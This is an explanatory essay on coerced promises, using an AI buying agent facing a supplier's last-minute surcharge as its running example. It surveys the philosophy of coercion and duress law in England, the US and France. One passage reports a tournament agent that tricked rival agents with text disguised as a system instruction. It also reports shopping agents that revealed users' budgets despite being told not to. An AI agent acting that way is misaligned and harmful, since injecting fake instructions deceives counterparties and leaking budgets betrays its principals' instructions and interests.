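# Should AI Agents Honor Commitments Extracted from Them Under Threat?

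## What is a commitment extracted under threat?

A coerced promise is one made to stop another party from carrying out a threat. It is an old question whether such promises bind the people, firms and states that make them. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to bargain and buy on someone else's behalf with little supervision.

Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agent has signed a contract with a supplier for goods the retailer needs for a sale. A few days before the sale, the supplier's agent says it will withhold the goods unless the price rises by $10,000. There is no time to buy elsewhere, and missing the sale would cost the retailer $100,000. The retailer's agent agrees. The goods arrive, the sale goes ahead, and some weeks later the extra $10,000 falls due.

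The retailer is the principal, the person or organisation an agent negotiates for. The counterparty is the other side, whether human or AI. Here, the counterparty is the supplier and the agent representing it.

### Giving in and paying up

The retailer's side has two decisions to make, some weeks apart. The buying agent must first decide, while the threat stands, whether to give in. If we consider this deal alone, the choice depends mostly on expected cost. For an agent that means to pay, agreeing costs $10,000, while refusing has an expected cost of $100,000 multiplied by the chance that the supplier would withhold the goods. Agreeing is therefore cheaper whenever that chance is above one in ten. An agent that does not mean to pay would agree however small the chance.

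Once the goods are on the shelves, the agent or the retailer must decide whether to pay the promised $10,000. The question of whether an agent should honor a coerced promise is about this decision. The $100,000 is no longer at stake, and paying would get the retailer nothing it doesn't already have. Any reason to pay must therefore come from something else, such as the promise itself, the law, or the retailer's future dealings.

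The later decision about whether to honor the promise arises only because the supplier's agent accepted a promise instead of demanding the money before releasing the goods. In *On Coerced Promises*, the philosopher Chwang imagines a mugger in the same position. His victim has no money on her, so he makes her promise, at gunpoint, to mail him some the next day. Chwang compares this to grasping at straws, because a mugger who takes $100 on the spot can expect to end up with more than one who takes a promise to mail $100.

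All this assumes that the threat is over. If the mugger can also threaten to find his victim next week and kill her unless the money arrives, then on Chwang's account he is coercing the payment itself, in a mugging that lasts several days, and her promise is irrelevant. Chwang rules this out by having the mugger leave the country for good. The retailer's case likewise requires a supplier with nothing further to withhold. If the supplier can hold back next month's shipment until the $10,000 arrives, the retailer is still deciding whether to give in to a threat. Many suppliers do have this kind of continuing leverage, so an agent would have to check whether the threat is over before reasoning about promises.

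Chwang counts a lawsuit as a continuing threat too. If a court would make the victim pay, the mugger can threaten to sue when the money is due. Chwang can set enforceable promises aside because he wants to explain why it is foolish to rely on a coerced promise. A retailer can't set them aside, and its lawyers would start by asking whether the threat was illegitimate and whether the retailer had any reasonable way out.

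### Threats, offers, hard bargaining and warnings

A threat is a statement that the speaker will make the other side worse off than it would otherwise be, or is entitled to be, unless it complies. An offer can be worded the same way. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* observes, from a company selling a life-saving drug. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation with which it is compared.

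The encyclopedia's procedure is to split the proposal into two halves and compare the one the recipient likes less with the baseline. The supplier's agent has said that the supplier will deliver the goods if the retailer agrees to pay more, and withhold them if the retailer refuses. The retailer likes the second half less. Its baseline is the signed contract, under which the goods come at the old price. Getting no goods is worse than that, so the message is a threat.

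If the supplier's agent instead proposes to deliver three days early for an extra $10,000, that is an offer, however badly the retailer wants the three days. If the retailer refuses, it still gets the goods on the agreed day at the agreed price, as the contract already required.

Hard bargaining happens before there is a contract. The supplier's agent knows what the sale is worth, quotes $10,000 more than last year, and will not move. The retailer may have few other sellers to go to, but it has no claim to last year's price. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), attributes a similar point to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt was arguing against Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion framed most of the later discussion. Nozick measured threats against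 the normal and expected course of events, but customers may well expect the old price even though nobody owes it to them.

Warnings are harder to tell from threats, because the pressure can be identical. Suppose the supplier's agent writes that a dock strike has closed the port, and that the goods will miss the sale unless the retailer pays $10,000 for air freight. The sums are the same as before. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* says that a warning reports a situation that exists independently of the speaker, whereas a threat creates the situation it describes. If the supplier's agent invented the strike, it has lied, and the retailer's complaint is fraud. If it says it will withhold the goods but is bluffing, it has still made a threat. Anderson compares the difference between a false warning and a bluff to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. A buying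 agent that sees only the message may be unable to tell which of these it is reading.

The parties may also disagree about the baseline. Suppose the contract lets the supplier pass on "exceptional" freight costs. Fuel has become more expensive, and the supplier's agent says that the clause covers the increase, which it puts at $10,000, and that nothing ships until the retailer accepts. The retailer's agent reads the clause more narrowly, and both sides may be sincere. If the supplier is right, the retailer was never entitled to the goods at the old price, and the supplier is insisting on its contract. If the supplier is wrong, it is making the original threat and offering a legal argument for it.

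A different sort of dispute arises when what usually happens is itself improper. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes the statistical baseline, what one would normally expect to happen, from the moral baseline, what morality requires. The two mostly agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer relative to an ordinary morning but a threat relative to what the slave is owed. A milder commercial case is a supplier that has demanded a last-minute surcharge before each of the past five sales. The retailer's agent has those sales in its records and fully expects a sixth demand, even though the contract does not provide for a surcharge.

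When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. Preference is unreliable as a general test, since customers would prefer free electricity, and a utility that cuts off people who do not pay would then be coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Alan Wertheimer's approach more promising. He asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating a right, and then whether the recipient had any reasonable alternative to giving in. This test suits commerce fairly well because a contract largely lists what each side ought to get, but it does not help interpret the freight clause.

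Anderson doubts that every threat to break a contract wrongs the other side. Firms often reopen signed agreements, with breach as the unspoken alternative, when circumstances change or the terms turn out to be ruinous for one of them. The other firm can refuse, wait, and seek redress if the breach comes. How much these options help depends on timing. One of Anderson's conditions for a credible threat is that the target cannot easily deflect or evade it. The retailer could have bought elsewhere two months before the sale, but it can't with only days to go.

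### Coerced and forced promises

Desperation alone does not make a promise coerced. Suppose the first supplier delivers as agreed, and then a flood ruins the goods in the retailer's warehouse days before the sale. A second supplier, which has no contract with the retailer and did not cause the flood, has replacements and asks $10,000 above its usual price, payable next month. The retailer stands to lose the same $100,000 and agrees for the same reason. The retailer has made a forced promise, which is one given because of need or danger that the other party did not create.

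Chwang's own example is a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and promises a shopkeeper money tomorrow for orange juice today. He holds that forced promises often bind morally and that coerced ones never do, though other philosophers dispute this. Whether or not he is right, the distinction matters to anyone who might need rescuing. The second supplier improved the retailer's position, and it would have had no reason to ship if it could not count on payment.

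The distinction is less clear when the rescuer helped cause the emergency. If the second supplier had quietly bought every other lot of the goods so that the retailer could not buy elsewhere, the philosopher David Zimmerman would call its proposal a coercive offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an employer who offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. Chwang replies that such an employer harms the islander and then exploits him, but does not coerce him. On either view, an agent trying to classify its own promise has to ask how its alternatives became so poor, because poor alternatives alone don't show whether the promise was extracted under threat.

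### What agents now buy and negotiate

Agents already strike deals with each other over real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office in which Claude agents did all the trading for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents haggled in ordinary language without checking back with their owners for approval, and the employees then met to hand over the goods their agents had promised, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world, and that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

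Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial, but some agents still did worse for their principals than others. In parallel runs, Anthropic compared its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, with its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The principals did not notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A retailer whose agent concedes too easily may not notice either.

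Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon's cloud business began letting companies give agents a budget and, if they choose, allow them to buy software without human approval. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that a person would always stay involved in deals of seven figures and up, far more than a $10,000 surcharge.

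Consumers have been slower to adopt agents. In survey figures from Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026), 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Some retail sites accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same shopping period a year earlier, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). The running example is therefore mainly a business problem for now.

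MIT researchers ran a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries. One agent, instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, did poorly because other agents kept walking away. That is encouraging, but Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side behaves badly. The retailer is in that position a few days before its sale.

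Agents also reveal private information. Another entrant in the tournament did well by sending text disguised as a system instruction, which tricked opposing agents into listing their offers from opening to final. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a test in which agents shopping for a phone routinely disclosed their users' budget limits after being told not to. If a buying agent reveals what a missed sale would cost, the supplier's agent knows how large a demand it can make.

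### The trouble with either answer

If the retailer's agent always pays what it has promised, a supplier that times its demand for the last few days before a sale can expect to get $10,000 by sending a message. Others may learn to do the same, depending on what they can find out about the agent's record. Keeping coerced promises may therefore encourage more threats.

A supplier that knows the agent never pays afterward gains nothing from the demand, but it can ask for the money in advance or refuse to ship. An honest supplier also has reason to worry. Suppose the dock strike is real, and the supplier can afford air freight only if the retailer reimburses the $10,000 next month. The supplier may fear that the retailer will call the request a threat and keep the money once it has the goods. If the agent's promise doesn't reassure the supplier, the goods stay at the port and the retailer loses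 its $100,000.

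## When does the law release someone from an agreement made under pressure?

Courts enforce most agreements that people make under pressure. A retailer that agrees to a high price because every other seller has run out must still pay it. The main exception is duress, which releases someone from an agreement induced by an illegitimate threat. In English law, a party claiming economic duress, where the threatened harm is financial, must show that the threat was illegitimate, that it caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative to giving in. The American test is much the same. The retailer with the $10,000 surcharge could probably meet it if its agent had looked for the goods elsewhere before agreeing and the retailer objected soon after the goods arrived.

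### From violence to financial loss

The common law, the judge-made law that England passed on to the United States, at first recognised duress only where someone threatened death, serious injury or imprisonment. Judges later extended it to threats against property, but only in part. In *Astley v Reynolds* (1731), a pawnbroker refused to return a customer's silver unless the customer paid more interest than he owed. The customer paid, sued, and recovered the excess. In *Skeate v Beale* (1841), a landlord had seized a tenant's goods, and the tenant promised to pay the rent claimed if he got them back. The court held him to the promise. So a person could recover money he had already paid to get his goods back, but if he had only promised to pay, he had to keep the promise.

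English judges gave up the restriction in the 1970s, when two trial judges recognised economic duress, as Lord Burrows recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed it in *The Universe Sentinel* (1983), where a federation of transport unions had kept a ship in port until its owners paid. Lord Diplock explained there that a victim of duress may fully understand what it is agreeing to, but can withdraw its consent because the pressure was illegitimate. A principal therefore doesn't lose the defence just because its agent calmly compared $10,000 with $100,000 before agreeing.

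American courts moved in the same direction. The usual statement of their position is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints its main sections on duress. Section 174 covers the rare case of physical compulsion, in which one person seizes another's hand and forces it to write a signature. No contract exists, because the victim never agreed to anything. Section 175 covers threats. A person who signs because of a threat has agreed, so the contract exists, but it is voidable, meaning it stands until the victim chooses to set it aside.

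### Which threats are illegitimate

Every bargain involves at least an implied threat not to deal, so Section 176 of the Restatement specifies which threats are improper. It is improper to threaten a crime, a tort (a civil wrong such as seizing someone's property), criminal prosecution, or a bad-faith lawsuit. A threat is also improper if making it breaches the duty of good faith that American law implies in every contract. If a court finds one of these threats, it does not consider whether the resulting deal was fair.

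Other threats are improper only if the resulting deal is unfair and there is a further problem. For example, the threatened act would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person threatening it, or that person gained the upper hand through earlier unfair dealing. The Restatement illustrates earlier unfair dealing with a seller who misleads a regular customer into expecting the usual price until it is too late to buy elsewhere, and then demands far more. The customer can escape the contract because the seller caused the difficulty. A customer who pays the same high price cannot escape if the seller merely discovered that the customer was desperate and that goods were scarce.

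The distinction can be harsh. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949), a woman stranded in Greece during the German occupation borrowed 500,000 drachmas, which she valued at $25, by promising to repay $2,000 after the war. A Texas trial court gave the lender $750 plus interest. The appeals court awarded the full $2,000 plus interest, because she had received exactly the drachmas she bargained for. She argued that she got too little in return and did not claim that anyone had threatened her. Her circumstances forced her to make the promise, but the lender had not caused the famine or the war.

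A threat to break a contract is the most common source of economic duress, but American law does not always treat such a threat as improper. If a builder digging a cellar hits unexpected rock, he has a reason to reopen the price. Under the Restatement, even if he refuses to continue without a new price, the owner's agreement to pay it is binding as long as the price is reasonable for the work, even at nine times the original. But if the builder stops halfway and refuses to finish unless the owner also hires him to dig a cellar elsewhere, the owner can set the second contract aside, because nothing about the first job entitled the builder to another.

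### How much the threat must have mattered

A victim may have had several reasons for agreeing. The leading case on this is *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian dispute decided in 1973 by the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia. Armstrong, the former chairman of a company, threatened to have its managing director, Barton, murdered. Barton signed a deed under which the company paid Armstrong off and Barton bought Armstrong's shares on generous terms. The trial judge accepted that Armstrong had made the threats but found Barton had signed mainly because he thought the deal was good for the company.

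The Privy Council released Barton anyway, holding by a majority that he could escape the agreement if the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even if he might well have signed without them. The majority borrowed this rule from the law of fraud, where a liar cannot defend a contract by arguing that the victim would probably have agreed to it regardless. It also required Armstrong to prove that his threats had contributed nothing to Barton's decision.

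English courts are less generous when the threat is financial. Lord Goff required in a 1992 shipping case that the pressure be "a significant cause" of the agreement, and in a later commercial case a judge refused relief partly because the pressure had too little effect on the decision to agree. The stricter rule makes sense for firms that often renegotiate contracts. If a retailer had already decided to offer $10,000 more to keep a valued supplier in business, a rude message from the supplier's agent should not undo the deal.

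American courts ask whether the threat substantially contributed to the particular victim's decision. A threat that would not move a reasonable person can still be duress if it frightened the person who received it. In the Restatement's example, a buyer threatens to poison a timid landowner unless the landowner sells. The drafters thought that timid people most needed protection, and that someone who set out to frighten them should not be able to object that they frightened too easily.

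### No reasonable way out

The law can require someone with a good alternative to take it rather than give in and complain later. English law imposes this requirement for economic duress, though apparently not for other kinds of threat, while United States law imposes it for threats generally. The Restatement rejects as too vague the older test of whether a brave man would have resisted, and uses a test based on what the victim could practically have done.

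A lawsuit is often a reasonable alternative to giving in, but not if it would come too late. If a repair shop refuses to return a machine until its owner pays for extra work, the owner can get a court order for the machine. But if he needs it urgently and delay would be costly, he may agree to the extra work and set the agreement aside afterward. When the threat is not to pay a debt, a lawsuit is usually a reasonable alternative, since most creditors can borrow while they sue.

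A creditor that settles for too little because it needs cash and cannot borrow may still have a case for undoing the settlement. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska* (1978), Totem, a small shipping company, billed Alyeska, a pipeline company, between $260,000 and $300,000 after an expensive voyage. Alyeska said that payment might take a day or six to eight months. Totem was close to bankruptcy and gave up its whole claim for $97,500. It later sued for the rest, and a trial judge dismissed the case. The Alaska Supreme Court revived it, holding that Totem was entitled to a trial on whether Alyeska had deliberately exploited its financial distress.

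### Demands for more money during a contract

Courts used to handle surcharges like the supplier's under the doctrine of consideration, without discussing duress. Consideration is the common-law requirement that a promise be given in exchange for something. A party that promises only what it already owes gives nothing new, so a promise to pay it extra is not binding.

The standard example is *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902), which appears in Open Casebook's *Enforceability*. Workers signed on in San Francisco to work the salmon season at a remote Alaskan harbor for $50 each plus two cents a fish. Soon after arriving, they stopped work and demanded $100. The season was short and the company could not replace them, so its superintendent agreed. When the men returned to San Francisco, the company paid only the original wage. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the men had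 promised nothing beyond the work they already owed.

The court's account may be unfair to the fishermen. They testified that the company had given them rotten nets, which would have reduced the part of their pay that depended on the catch. The trial judge disbelieved them, reasoning that no cannery would sabotage its own supply of fish. The legal scholar Debora Threedy reviewed the trial transcript and other records and found the question much more open. The men may have mistaken unfamiliar nets for bad ones, or the nets may have been poor, since the company had a possible motive for supplying them. If the nets were bad, the men were asking for compensation rather than taking advantage of the company's position.

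A rule about consideration does not depend on why someone asked for more, so it blocks a reasonable request as easily as extortion, and an extortionist can get around it by adding something trivial to their side of the bargain. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a man who collected the garbage of Newport, Rhode Island, for $137,000 a year asked the city for another $10,000 a year because the city, which usually gained 20 to 25 homes annually, had suddenly gained 400. The council questioned him in public and agreed. A resident sued to get the money back, but the state's supreme court upheld the payments. It adopted the rule in section 89 of the Restatement, under which a change to an unfinished contract is binding if it is fair given circumstances the parties did not anticipate. The court added that both sides must have agreed voluntarily.

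American states went further for sales of goods. Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every state has adopted, removes the need for consideration when the parties change a contract of sale. Under the official comment, the parties must still act in good faith, and a modification extorted "without legitimate commercial reason" has no effect. A market change that turns the contract into a loss can be a legitimate reason, even if it would not excuse the seller from delivering.

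The section also lets parties agree that only signed changes will count. In New York, a "signed writing or other signed record" has satisfied such a clause since June 2026, according to the statute on the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* page. A retailer could use such a clause to stop a buying agent from changing a price in a chat, although an agent with authority to sign could still agree to a change under pressure.

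English law reached a similar position through *Williams v Roffey Bros* (1989). Roffey, a building firm refurbishing 27 flats, hired a carpenter, Williams, for £20,000. The price was too low, Williams ran short of money, and Roffey faced a penalty if the flats were late. Roffey offered him £575 more for each flat he finished. He finished eight, Roffey paid him only a small part of the extra, and he sued. The Court of Appeal held that Roffey had to pay. Avoiding the penalty and the trouble of finding another carpenter was a practical benefit to Roffey, and that benefit was enough consideration so long as Williams had not used duress or fraud. Roffey had proposed the extra payment itself, and Williams had not threatened to stop work.

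After *Roffey*, a threatened buyer in England can rarely rely on a lack of consideration. On-time delivery would have been a practical benefit to the retailer too, worth $100,000, so its case in England would depend almost entirely on duress.

### The retailer's $10,000

The Restatement contains an illustration very close to the retailer's case. A seller improperly refuses to deliver unless the buyer agrees to a higher price. The buyer needs the goods urgently, looks for them elsewhere, finds none, and agrees. The buyer can set the change aside. In the next illustration, which is otherwise identical, the buyer could have found other goods but did not try, so it has to pay the higher price. If a purchasing agent gives in within seconds, without contacting another seller, its principal may therefore lose the defence. The agent should keep a record of whom it asked.

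The supplier is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the retailer should have refused and sued for its lost $100,000. A judgment would arrive long after the sale, and the Restatement says that a legal remedy is no answer if it would not give effective relief in the circumstances. Causation is also easy to show, because the threat was the agent's only reason to pay more. The supplier's best defence would be that the threat was not improper, but it would need a commercial reason for the higher price, and knowing that the retailer has a sale on Friday does not count as one.

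An honest supplier is in a much better position. If a dock strike has closed the port and the $10,000 covers the cost of air freight, the supplier can document a reason that neither side foresaw. The retailer would probably have to pay next month, even though it was just as desperate. A court could give the supplier some of the assurance it needs, though perhaps only after a lawsuit that costs more than $10,000.

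The outcome of the dispute over "exceptional" freight costs is less certain. If both sides sincerely read the clause differently, the $10,000 looks like a settlement, and courts generally uphold settlements of claims made in good faith. Otherwise, any company that settled under pressure could later reopen the question of who had been right. If the supplier never believed its own reading, the clause was only an excuse for threatening to break the contract.

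### Threats to do something lawful

Some of the strongest threats are legal. A supplier can refuse to renew an expiring contract, which may hurt a dependent retailer more than one late delivery would. The UK Supreme Court considered such threats in the Times Travel case.

Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but flights to Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airlines (PIAC) was the only airline flying there directly from the UK. Several agents were suing PIAC for commission they said it had not paid, but Times Travel, under pressure from PIAC, had not joined them. In September 2012, PIAC gave notice that it would end its contracts with all its UK agents. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. Its contract with Times Travel allowed both actions. Within days, Times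 Travel signed a new contract giving up all its claims for past commission, the largest worth about £1.2 million. PIAC had shown a Times Travel director a draft but had refused to let him take a copy to a lawyer.

The trial judge found that PIAC owed most of this commission but had genuinely believed that it did not. He set the new contract aside for duress. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Times Travel. The justices also agreed that a threat to do something lawful can sometimes be duress. A blackmailer, for example, usually threatens something he has a right to do, such as telling the police the truth.

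Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, found only two situations in which English courts had granted relief. In one, a person uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit, as when a bank hinted in the 1860s that it would have a forger prosecuted unless his father took on the debt. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position and then makes it drop the claim.

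Lord Hodge's main examples of such manoeuvring were *Borrelli v Ting* and *The Cenk K*. Ting, the former chairman of a collapsed company, used forgery and false evidence to block a rescue plan until the liquidators, who were running out of time, promised not to pursue him. In *The Cenk K*, shipowners broke a contract by hiring out the promised ship to someone else. They said they would find a replacement and cover the customer's losses, so the customer did not look for another ship. When it was too late to look, they refused to provide the replacement unless the customer gave up its claim.

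In Lord Hodge's view, PIAC had done nothing comparable. It had used its monopoly ruthlessly, but English law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power and no general duty to bargain in good faith. He would have reached the same result even if PIAC had known that it owed the money.

Lord Burrows disagreed on that last point. He thought a demand that someone give up a claim was illegitimate if the party making it had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim. PIAC had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its tickets, but its demand was not illegitimate under his test because the airline honestly, though mistakenly, believed it had a defence to the commission claim.

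The two judges also disagreed about an earlier case, *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*. A cigarette distributor had delivered a load to the wrong warehouse, where thieves took it. The distributor wrongly but honestly believed that the buyer still had to pay the £17,000 price, and threatened to withdraw the buyer's credit. The buyer paid and could not recover the money on the ground of duress. Lord Burrows thought the buyer should have won if the distributor had known that nothing was due, but Lord Hodge disagreed.

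Each had a reasonable worry about the other's test. Lord Burrows thought that words like "reprehensible" would leave businesses unsure what a court would tolerate. Lord Hodge replied that bad faith is hard to prove, because companies often settle disputes without a clear view of their rights. He added that knowingly demanding money one isn't owed is hard to distinguish from demanding an outrageous price. Lord Burrows answered this second point by saying that a party that demands a high price for a new contract is not lying about an existing debt.

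His test seems better suited to a supplier that knows it owes the retailer $50,000 for last year's late deliveries, cuts the retailer's supply as far as the contract permits, and offers to restore it if the retailer waives the debt. But the majority's view is the law in England, and the retailer would probably lose under it. An American court might well release the retailer from the agreement. In one Restatement illustration, an employer threatens to dismiss a worker unless he gives up a claim against it. The employer was free to dismiss him at any time, yet the worker can set the release aside because the threat breached the duty of good faith.

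### Setting the agreement aside in time

A contract made under duress is voidable, which means the victim can choose to cancel it or keep it. If the victim confirms the agreement after the pressure has ended, or behaves as if they accept it, they have affirmed it and must perform it. Lord Diplock included this limit when he explained economic duress in *The Universe Sentinel*.

The retailer could lose its claim by waiting too long to bring it, as the buyers did in *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1978), one of the cases that established economic duress. After the dollar lost value, a shipyard demanded 10% more for a ship it was building. The buyers had a profitable charter waiting for the ship, so they agreed while reserving their rights. They later paid in full without protest, took delivery, and waited about eight months before claiming the money back. The judge accepted that the shipyard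 had used economic duress but held that the buyers had affirmed the deal by waiting so long after they had the ship.

A prompt protest therefore matters. The customer in *The Cenk K* accepted the shipowners' terms "under protest" and explained that it had no time to do otherwise, which made its position easy to prove later. But a protest can also provoke the threatened harm. If the retailer's agent says on Tuesday that it does not intend to pay, the supplier may keep the goods. Lord Scarman, another of the judges in *The Universe Sentinel*, said that a victim's silence would not help the bully if the victim had no practical choice. Once the goods are in its warehouse, the retailer no longer has that excuse and should protest to the supplier in writing.

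If the surcharge is set aside, the original contract remains and the retailer still owes the old price. If the retailer has already paid the additional $10,000, it can claim the money back, which lawyers call restitution. The supplier keeps any valid claim it had before making the threat. Under the Restatement, an employer that gets an embezzler to sign a $5,000 promissory note by threatening prosecution cannot enforce the note, but it can still sue for the money he stole.

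A contract signed under threat may still be binding if the threat came from someone outside the contract. Suppose a freight company threatens to destroy the retailer's stock unless the retailer signs a contract with a supplier that knows nothing about the threat. Section 175 protects the supplier if it gives something of value, which can be just a return promise, or commits itself in reliance on the deal before it has reason to know of the duress. If the supplier learns of the threat before promising anything, the retailer can set the contract aside.

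A similar rule applies to property. If the supplier's agent had demanded a crate of phones instead of $10,000, and the supplier had sold the phones to an innocent buyer, that buyer would own them and the retailer could claim only against the supplier. If someone had physically forced the retailer's manager to sign the phones away, the contract would have been void rather than voidable, and the retailer could have recovered the phones even from the innocent buyer.

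### Undue influence, and lenders who should have asked

Pressure can be improper without a threat. The law can release someone from an agreement on the ground of undue influence if it was obtained by abusing their trust, their dependence or a position of power over them. Section 177 of the Restatement defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will look after their interests.

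*Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) shows how undue influence differs from duress. California police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. They told him that they were trying to help, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the matter unless he resigned at once. He signed, and a court later dismissed the charges. The appeals court found no duress, because the officials had the right, and even the duty, to begin dismissal proceedings. But it allowed him to sue for undue influence. Its list of warning signs included an unusual time and place, an insistence on finishing immediately, and several people persuading one person who has no adviser.

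English law distinguishes actual from presumed undue influence. To establish actual influence, the victim must prove what the other person did. This is often impossible when the pressure took place over years of private conversation, so a court may presume the influence instead. The House of Lords set out how in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a group of cases in which most of the claimants were wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. A claimant must show that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely. Courts presume the trust as well in some relationships, such as solicitor and client, but not between husband and wife, and they would not presume it between a supplier and a retailer bargaining at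 arm's length.

In *Etridge*, the husbands had put pressure on their wives, but the banks held the mortgages. A bank that has lent money in good faith resembles the innocent supplier in the freight example, so the judges had to decide when a bank ought to suspect undue influence, or in legal terms is "put on inquiry". They ruled that whenever one partner in a non-commercial relationship offers to guarantee the other's debts, the bank must take precautions. These include contacting the guarantor directly and obtaining written confirmation that a solicitor has explained the risks to her in a meeting without the other partner. If the bank does not take these steps and she signed under undue influence, she may be able to set the mortgage aside.

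A loan that both partners take out for themselves does not normally put a bank on inquiry. In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided whether a loan does so when part of it benefits both partners and part benefits only one. Catherine Waller-Edwards had owned her home outright before she met Nicholas Bishop, a property developer. He persuaded her to exchange it and £150,000 in savings for a house he was building. According to the UK Supreme Court's case page for *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)*, the bank lent £384,000 in 2013. Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court clarifies ‘Put on Inquiry’ Threshold in Undue Influence Cases* reports that about £39,500 of the loan, roughly a tenth, went toward debts that were Bishop's alone.

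The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether it was really for Bishop's purposes, according to Taylor Wessing's *From grey to black and white* (2025). It found for the bank on that basis, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* explains that a lender is now on inquiry whenever more than a trivial part of a joint, non-commercial loan is for one borrower's sole benefit, and must then make sure that the other borrower receives independent legal advice. Banks will have to arrange advice for many couples who don't need it, but a clerk can apply the rule from the application form without assessing the couple's relationship.

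### Bargains made in danger at sea

A court usually either enforces an agreement made under duress or sets it aside. Salvage law, which governs rewards for saving ships and cargo, has long allowed a third result, in which the court replaces the agreed price with a fair one. A captain whose ship is drifting toward rocks will agree to almost any price for a tow. Under ordinary contract law, he would usually have to keep this forced promise. But if he owed nothing, tug crews would have less reason to come.

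Courts that hear shipping cases replace an extortionate price for rescue with a fair one. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were sheltering in a harbor when one began to drag toward the other. A tug's master offered help on the terms "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master accepted. The court set the bargain aside and awarded £200. In *The Medina* (1876), a captain demanded £4,000 to take about 550 pilgrims off a rock in the Red Sea, and the court allowed him £1,800.

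The 1989 International Convention on Salvage keeps this power. Under article 7, a court may cancel or change a salvage contract if the parties made it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the service. When a court sets the reward itself, it considers the value of what the salvor saved, the danger, the salvor's skill and costs, and how well the rescue went. The second supplier, which sells replacement goods after the flood, is also a kind of rescuer, but no rule like article 7 applies to ordinary sales on land. An English or American court would probably make the retailer pay the whole $10,000 premium.

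### The French Civil Code

French law comes closer to making such an adjustment part of its general rules, although the remedy is to annul the contract rather than reprice it. Duress, which French law calls *violence*, does not have to be physical. Under article 1140 of the Civil Code, as reformed in 2016, duress exists when a party agrees under pressure that makes it fear considerable harm to its person or wealth, or to those close to it. The supplier's threat to a $100,000 sale could qualify. The article does not separately require that the victim had no reasonable alternative. According to Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, this is typical of continental Europe, where it is generally enough that an illegal threat caused the agreement.

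Under article 1141, a threat of legal action is duress only if someone diverts the legal process from its purpose or uses it to obtain a manifestly excessive advantage. Article 1142 makes duress a ground for annulment whether it comes from the other party or from a third person, with no exception for a counterparty that acted in good faith. In France, then, the retailer that signed because of the freight company's threat could escape its agreement with the supplier, even though the supplier knew nothing about the threat.

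Article 1143 extends duress to a party that abuses the other's dependence on it, obtains a commitment that the other would not otherwise have made, and gains a manifestly excessive advantage. No threat is necessary, and English law has no close counterpart. Times Travel, which depended on a single airline and gave up claims worth more than £1 million to keep its tickets, would have had a much better argument under this article than under English law. The flooded retailer might also try to use it, but would have to show that it depended on the second supplier in particular, since a 2018 amendment ruled out dependence in general, and that $10,000 was manifestly excessive for goods that saved it $100,000.

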